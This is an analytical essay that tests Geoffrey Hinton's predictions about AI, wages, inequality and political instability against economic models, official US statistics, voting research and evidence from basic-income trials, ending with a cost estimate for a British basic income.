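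A simple textbook formula shows how wages can fall. Let *K* be ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, *L* the work that people do, and *A* the work that AI does equally well:

Output = K^(1/3) × (L + A)^(2/3)

Wage = 2/3 × (K ÷ (L + A))^(1/3)

If AI does as much work as people do, *L* + *A* doubles. With the same buildings and machinery, output rises by 59 per cent, but wages fall by 21 per cent and the labour share drops from two-thirds to one-third. Wages fall because each unit of work now has half as much capital. If ordinary capital also doubles, wages return to their old level, though the labour share stays at one-third. In this model, therefore, wages fall only if AI is a perfect substitute for people and ordinary capital grows more slowly than *L* + *A*.

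In October 2026, the economist Paul Krugman argued that spending on AI was crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing and manufacturing. Data centres use a lot of capital and employ very few people, so this shift reduces the demand for labour. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he concludes that mass unemployment is unlikely but that wages will grow more slowly and could even fall in real terms. He also expects labour's share of income to decline faster than before.

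Krugman therefore doubts Hinton's second step but accepts much of the third. The mechanism Krugman describes would hold down wages even if AI replaced no clerks, so evidence that jobs are surviving doesn't refute it. But it depends on the investment boom. If companies stopped building data centres, money could flow back to houses and factories.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a slower process that is closer to Hinton's claim that AI will learn the new jobs as well as the old ones. Workers whose tasks AI takes over move to tasks for which AI has little data. That helps their wages for a while, but their work generates the missing data, AI learns the new tasks too, and wages stagnate in the long run. Stagnant wages are a milder outcome than the poverty Hinton predicts.

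*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic, estimating that further automation would raise average wages while reducing the labour share. It says inequality would still increase, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital. The models thus give much more support to Hinton's claim that the gap between rich and poor will widen than to his claim that most people will be poorer.

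### Incomes, profits and wealth in 2026

In August 2026, The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* reported mounting evidence that AI was helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. Official figures confirm that owners are doing well, but they provide much less information about AI's role.

The labour share of US non-farm business output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The September edition had given 52.8 per cent for the previous quarter, which the Bureau must since have revised upwards, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

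Average pay has nevertheless grown, though more slowly than output:

| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in real hourly pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Over the three full years, output per hour rose by 7.7 per cent and real hourly pay by 3.7 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the Bureau adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices businesses charge. Still, the figures roughly match the worked example, where workers gained and owners gained more.

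Household incomes don't show most people becoming poorer either. The median was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that this was a record and 2.6 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. But it was only 2.5 per cent above 2019, whereas the median had risen by 19 per cent in the six years before 2019. Rugaber attributes the slow growth to inflation, most of which came before companies used AI widely.

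In 2025, middle incomes grew slightly faster than those at the top tenth, which rose by 1.7 per cent. The poorest tenth did worst, with incomes falling slightly to just over $20,000. Equitable Growth (2026), a research group that studies inequality, cites a broader official measure that shows incomes rising by 1.5 per cent for the poorest fifth and 2.1 per cent for all households. Both measures show the poorest falling behind other households, but only the first shows their incomes declining.

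The Census figures leave out capital gains, through which AI has probably enriched people most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that AI accounted for the vast majority of growth in the stock market, in which most Americans have little money. According to Barr, the poorer half of US households hold less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth, the richest tenth 59 per cent, and the richest thousandth 15 per cent. Jennifer Harris, in an essay quoted in *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026), cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's figure that 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, an average of about $95 billion each. Not all of that came from AI.

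Most of these trends are older than ChatGPT. *Resolving the automation paradox* cites official figures that show the US labour share falling from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. These figures may not use the same definition as the 53.0 per cent for 2026, so the later fall is hard to measure exactly. Baker wrote in 2023 that most of the upward redistribution of the previous four decades had been from low earners to high earners, rather than from workers to owners. Krugman dates the big rise in earnings inequality to between 1980 and 2000, and says the gains have since gone increasingly to a small group who live off their assets.

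So far, AI has most clearly enriched people who already owned shares. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, many of which companies have not yet earned. If AI companies can't earn back what they have spent, the richest households will lose the most money, and the wealth gap will narrow for a reason Hinton didn't predict.

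## Political instability and the case for a basic income

Hinton gave his bluntest political warning in December 2024 at Nobel Minds, a televised discussion among that year's laureates at the Royal Palace in Stockholm. The host asked whether higher productivity from automation would be good for society. He replied that it ought to be but would widen the gap between the rich and the people who lost their jobs. "As soon as you increase that gap, you get fertile ground for fascism," he said, according to a transcript on the note-taking site Coconote. In November 2026 he was still warning of "society being torn apart", TechRadar reported.

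"As soon as" is too strong, because income inequality rose sharply in Britain and the United States in the 1980s and both remained democracies. "Fertile ground" is a more modest claim, that a wider gap makes extremism more likely. Researchers have tested something close to it, but they have mostly studied people whose jobs were at risk rather than the gap itself.

### Robots and the radical right

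The most relevant evidence comes from factory robots. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupation each person would probably have had before robots spread, because someone who had already lost a factory job to a robot might now work in a shop and appear safe. To measure each person's vulnerability, they combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that occupation and how fast the country was installing robots.

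People with high exposure (the 75th percentile) were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people with low exposure (the 25th), according to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked. That difference is large relative to average support for such parties in the sample, which was about 5 per cent. In northern France in 2002, the difference reached 6.5 points. The link remained when the researchers controlled for hostility to immigration, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation.

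Robots might also have spread fastest in countries that were changing politically for other reasons. To address this, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used the pace of robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in each one. It found that people with more exposure to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. This is roughly the route from automation to political trouble that Hinton has in mind.

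But Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that automation was one of many causes of the radical right's rise, and the study doesn't show that it was the main one. Exposure to automation also raised support for the radical left, though by less, and Stanig suspected that anger had turned rightwards partly because trade unions had declined. If he is right, the same job losses could have different political effects in a country with strong unions.

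Voting for a radical-right party is also far from supporting fascism. The size of the effect may not be the same today, since these parties have grown so much. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* reports that the Freedom Party won 28.85 per cent of the vote in Austria in 2024 and Alternative for Germany won 20.8 per cent in 2025. The study does not show how voters react when rising share prices put the rich further ahead and nobody loses a job.

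### How voters have reacted to AI

So far, fear of AI hasn't had the same effect as robots. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. People who thought AI would take their job within ten years were not significantly more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

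One reason may be that many of them weren't pessimistic about work overall. Among people who valued their job mainly for its purpose, company or status and expected AI to replace it, about half thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry. British respondents who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". A single survey can't show which belief came first, and a gloomy person might hold both. Most respondents were also reacting to something that hasn't yet happened to them.

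Politicians haven't given these voters much direction either. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify what members of 33 national parliaments said about AI and work between 2023 and 2026. Radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and wanted more investment in it, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely than others to vote for them. The radical left was the most critical of AI. But even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work.

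This could change quickly if a politician saw an advantage in it. GZERO Media notes that in 2016 Donald Trump built a new coalition partly on blue-collar anger over jobs lost to automation and globalisation.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave candidates a chance to try this with AI. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, as well as on electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. But the newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

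The midterms are a poor test of Hinton's forecast, because unemployment was about 4 per cent and most voters had heard about mass job losses but not experienced them. They do show that worry about AI can be an issue in an election without disrupting it. Any votes it changed went mostly from one established party to another.

### Anger and bargaining power

Hinton claimed in Stockholm and in his Time essay that poverty and anger destabilise democracy. People often confuse this with a claim he made in neither place, that workers nobody needs lose the bargaining power to demand a share of the wealth. Such workers can't usefully strike, and a government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep them content.

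The two claims lead to different futures. Anger produces riots and extremist parties, whereas a loss of bargaining power could produce a calm country in which most people are poor and can do little about it. The second outcome isn't inevitable in a democracy, because people without jobs can still vote. Politicians take great care not to offend pensioners, for example, even though pensioners can't strike.

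In *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, the political economist Carlos Felipe Balcazar thinks that workers may not unite. He compares them with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Machines made many of the Luddites' skills worthless at once, which gave the workers a common cause. In a modern factory, automation hurts the assembler but makes the machine specialist more productive. The assembler earns about 70 per cent of the specialist's wage and has good reason to protest, while the specialist would lose money by joining in.

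Balcazar therefore thinks fears of an uprising are exaggerated, but he agrees with Hinton that the rich will gain. If workers are divided, they will find it harder to win the redistribution that would help those who lose out.

His argument is convincing as long as AI leaves plenty of workers better off, but he gives a weak reason for expecting that. He cites Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running (the halting problem). Answering complaint letters doesn't require solving that problem. If Hinton is right that AI will replace nearly everyone who does routine mental work, office workers will be in much the same position as the Luddites, and may unite as they did. The British government defeated the Luddites with troops and the courts, but most Luddites, unlike most office workers today, couldn't vote.

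### The advice to Downing Street

Hinton's best-known proposal for sharing the gains is a universal basic income. He told BBC Newsnight in May 2024 that "people in Downing Street" had consulted him and he had told them it was a good idea. He didn't say in that remark whom he had advised or when, and the advice may not have reached Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister at the time of the interview.

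Some reports presented Hinton's opinion on a basic income as a demand. BBC's *We'll need universal basic income* begins with Hinton saying that the government will have to establish one, and the headline of IBTimes UK's *'AI Godfather' Says AI Will 'Take Lots Of Mundane Jobs'* adds that he "urges" Britain to adopt it. Hinton described something less formal, in which officials asked for his opinion and he gave it. He did not mention an amount, a tax to pay for it or a date.

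A government spokesman said there were no plans to introduce a basic income. Sunak's Conservatives lost power to Labour two months after the interview, and Labour hasn't introduced one either.

### Money and dignity

By the end of 2024 Hinton sounded less sure of the answer. In an interview in Stockholm on 6 December, published by the Nobel Prize organisation as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that some people would lose their jobs while others got rich. "We need to figure out what to do about that," he said, "although it's not clear what to do." In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that a basic income "won't deal with human dignity", because people get a sense of worth from their jobs.

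Hinton probably hadn't changed his mind about the money. In the Diary of a CEO interview three months earlier, he had called a basic income a good start that would stop people starving, and then made the same point about dignity. He seems to think a basic income is necessary but not enough, which is also Jacobs's conclusion.

To test how much people value their work apart from the pay, Jacobs asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, and raised the offer in steps. A quarter refused an income equal to their full salary, and a fifth refused even 120 per cent of it. Those who refused were spread fairly evenly across high and low earners.

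Hinton's objection describes a large minority of workers well, but three-quarters said they would give up their job for the same money or less. They answered as individuals who could choose to leave while their friends kept working. Losing a job to a machine might be more humiliating than choosing to leave, or less so if it happened to everyone.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most. A third chose purpose, and only 26 per cent chose pay. The figure for pay is probably too low, because when people rated pay and something else equally highly, his method usually counted them under the other value. He also asked what they would do if they lost their job but had a guaranteed income. Of those who cared most about purpose, 57 per cent said they would volunteer or care for someone. Of those who cared most about status, 55 per cent said they would look for paid work or start a business.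 The volunteers could find a use for their time in the world Hinton predicts, but many of the job-seekers would be disappointed.

Dignity is also relevant to Hinton's fear of fascism. Jacobs reviews research which found that welfare payments didn't stop workers who had lost out to earlier technology from turning to populist parties. One explanation is that they resented their loss of status more than their loss of income. If that is also true of workers who lose out to AI, a basic income could prevent a good deal of poverty and still leave much of the anger that worries Hinton.

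### The American cash trial

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the best-known American trial of regular cash payments, run by the non-profit OpenResearch. According to TechSpot, the trial gave 3,000 people on low incomes either $1,000 or $50 a month for three years. Participants were chosen at random to receive the larger sum, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the extra money.

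*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received $1,000 were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. OpenResearch also found that recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, much of it on food, rent and transport. They felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

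These results answer one common objection to a basic income, that people would stop working in large numbers. But they can't show what would happen after mass job losses, for several reasons:

- The participants lived in an ordinary economy, and most of those who wanted work could find it.
- The payment was usually a supplement to wages. A clerk who lost a $50,000 job would get back less than a quarter of it from $12,000 a year.
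- The money came from donors. A national scheme would have to raise it in taxes, which would affect wages, prices and investment.
- Everyone knew that the payments would end after three years, which was a good reason to keep a job.

The trial also couldn't test Hinton's point about dignity, since the participants' neighbours and former colleagues still had work.

### What a British payment would cost

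The United Kingdom has nearly 70 million people, of whom about 55 million are adults. Paying each adult £500 a month would cost:

55 million × £6,000 = £330 billion a year

A basic income of £6,000 a year would cost roughly what income tax raises, but it is only about half of a full state pension. A payment as large as the pension would cost about twice as much.

The net burden would be smaller than these totals, because most people would pay for some or all of their own basic income through higher taxes. Suppose taxable income averages £30,000 per adult and the government adds 20 percentage points to the tax rate on all of it. Someone on £30,000 pays £6,000 more and gets £6,000 back. Someone on £10,000 gains £4,000, and someone on £60,000 loses £6,000. The government could also save money by cutting some existing benefits, though people who depend on those benefits might be worse off.

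Funding a basic income this way would be harder if Hinton is right. If AI cuts average taxable income by a fifth, to £24,000, the extra tax has to rise from 20 to 25 percentage points. Wages would be less able to fund the payment just when people needed it most, so the government would have to tax profits much more heavily. Colantone, one of the economists who studied robots and voting, told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and so produce money that governments could redistribute.

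Helping only the people who lose their jobs would be much cheaper. If five million did, paying each of them £20,000 a year would cost £100 billion, less than a third of what it would cost to give everyone £6,000. But officials would have to check who was entitled to the money, and people who found a new job would lose the payment. Hinton's case for a universal payment is therefore strongest if job losses are so widespread that checking becomes pointless.

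Altman has suggested a different kind of payment, in which everyone gets a share of the computing power of a future AI model to use, sell or give away. This would make everyone a part-owner of the technology, but the share would lose value if computing became cheap. People would also have to sell it to pay the rent.

### Who could enact it

Hinton has been much clearer about the danger than about which taxes or laws would prevent it. In November 2026, TechRadar reported, he said that governments might not regulate AI properly until it caused a serious incident, such as an attack on the financial system or power cuts. Such an incident might well force governments to act. But job losses can build up over years without any single event that forces a response, so governments can easily put off a decision about inequality.

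Few politicians are asking for a basic income. Chueri and Törnberg found that compensation, which includes basic income, unemployment insurance and shorter working hours, made up only 2.3 per cent of the responses to AI that members of parliament proposed. Investment and support for adopting AI made up 55.2 per cent, regulation 21.8 per cent and training 20.6 per cent. The researchers counted robot taxes as regulation, so there may be more interest in taxing automation than the 2.3 per cent suggests. Still, parties in government, which write the budgets, were keener on adopting AI than parties in opposition.

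In the United States, the technology industry spent heavily on the midterm elections to influence who would write the rules on AI. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* describes Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group with $100 million. According to Transformer's analysis after the vote, the industry's groups did poorly and strong AI legislation became much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. Such legislation might not redistribute anything. The campaign's closest equivalent to a tax on AI was probably a promise by Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, to make data centres pay more. GZERO Media links that promise to anger about electricity bills.

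A British government with a majority in Parliament could pass a basic income much more easily than Congress could, but it would have more trouble collecting the money to fund it, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Britain can tax a London insurer that replaces its clerks with AI, but much of what the insurer pays for the software may end up as profit in California.
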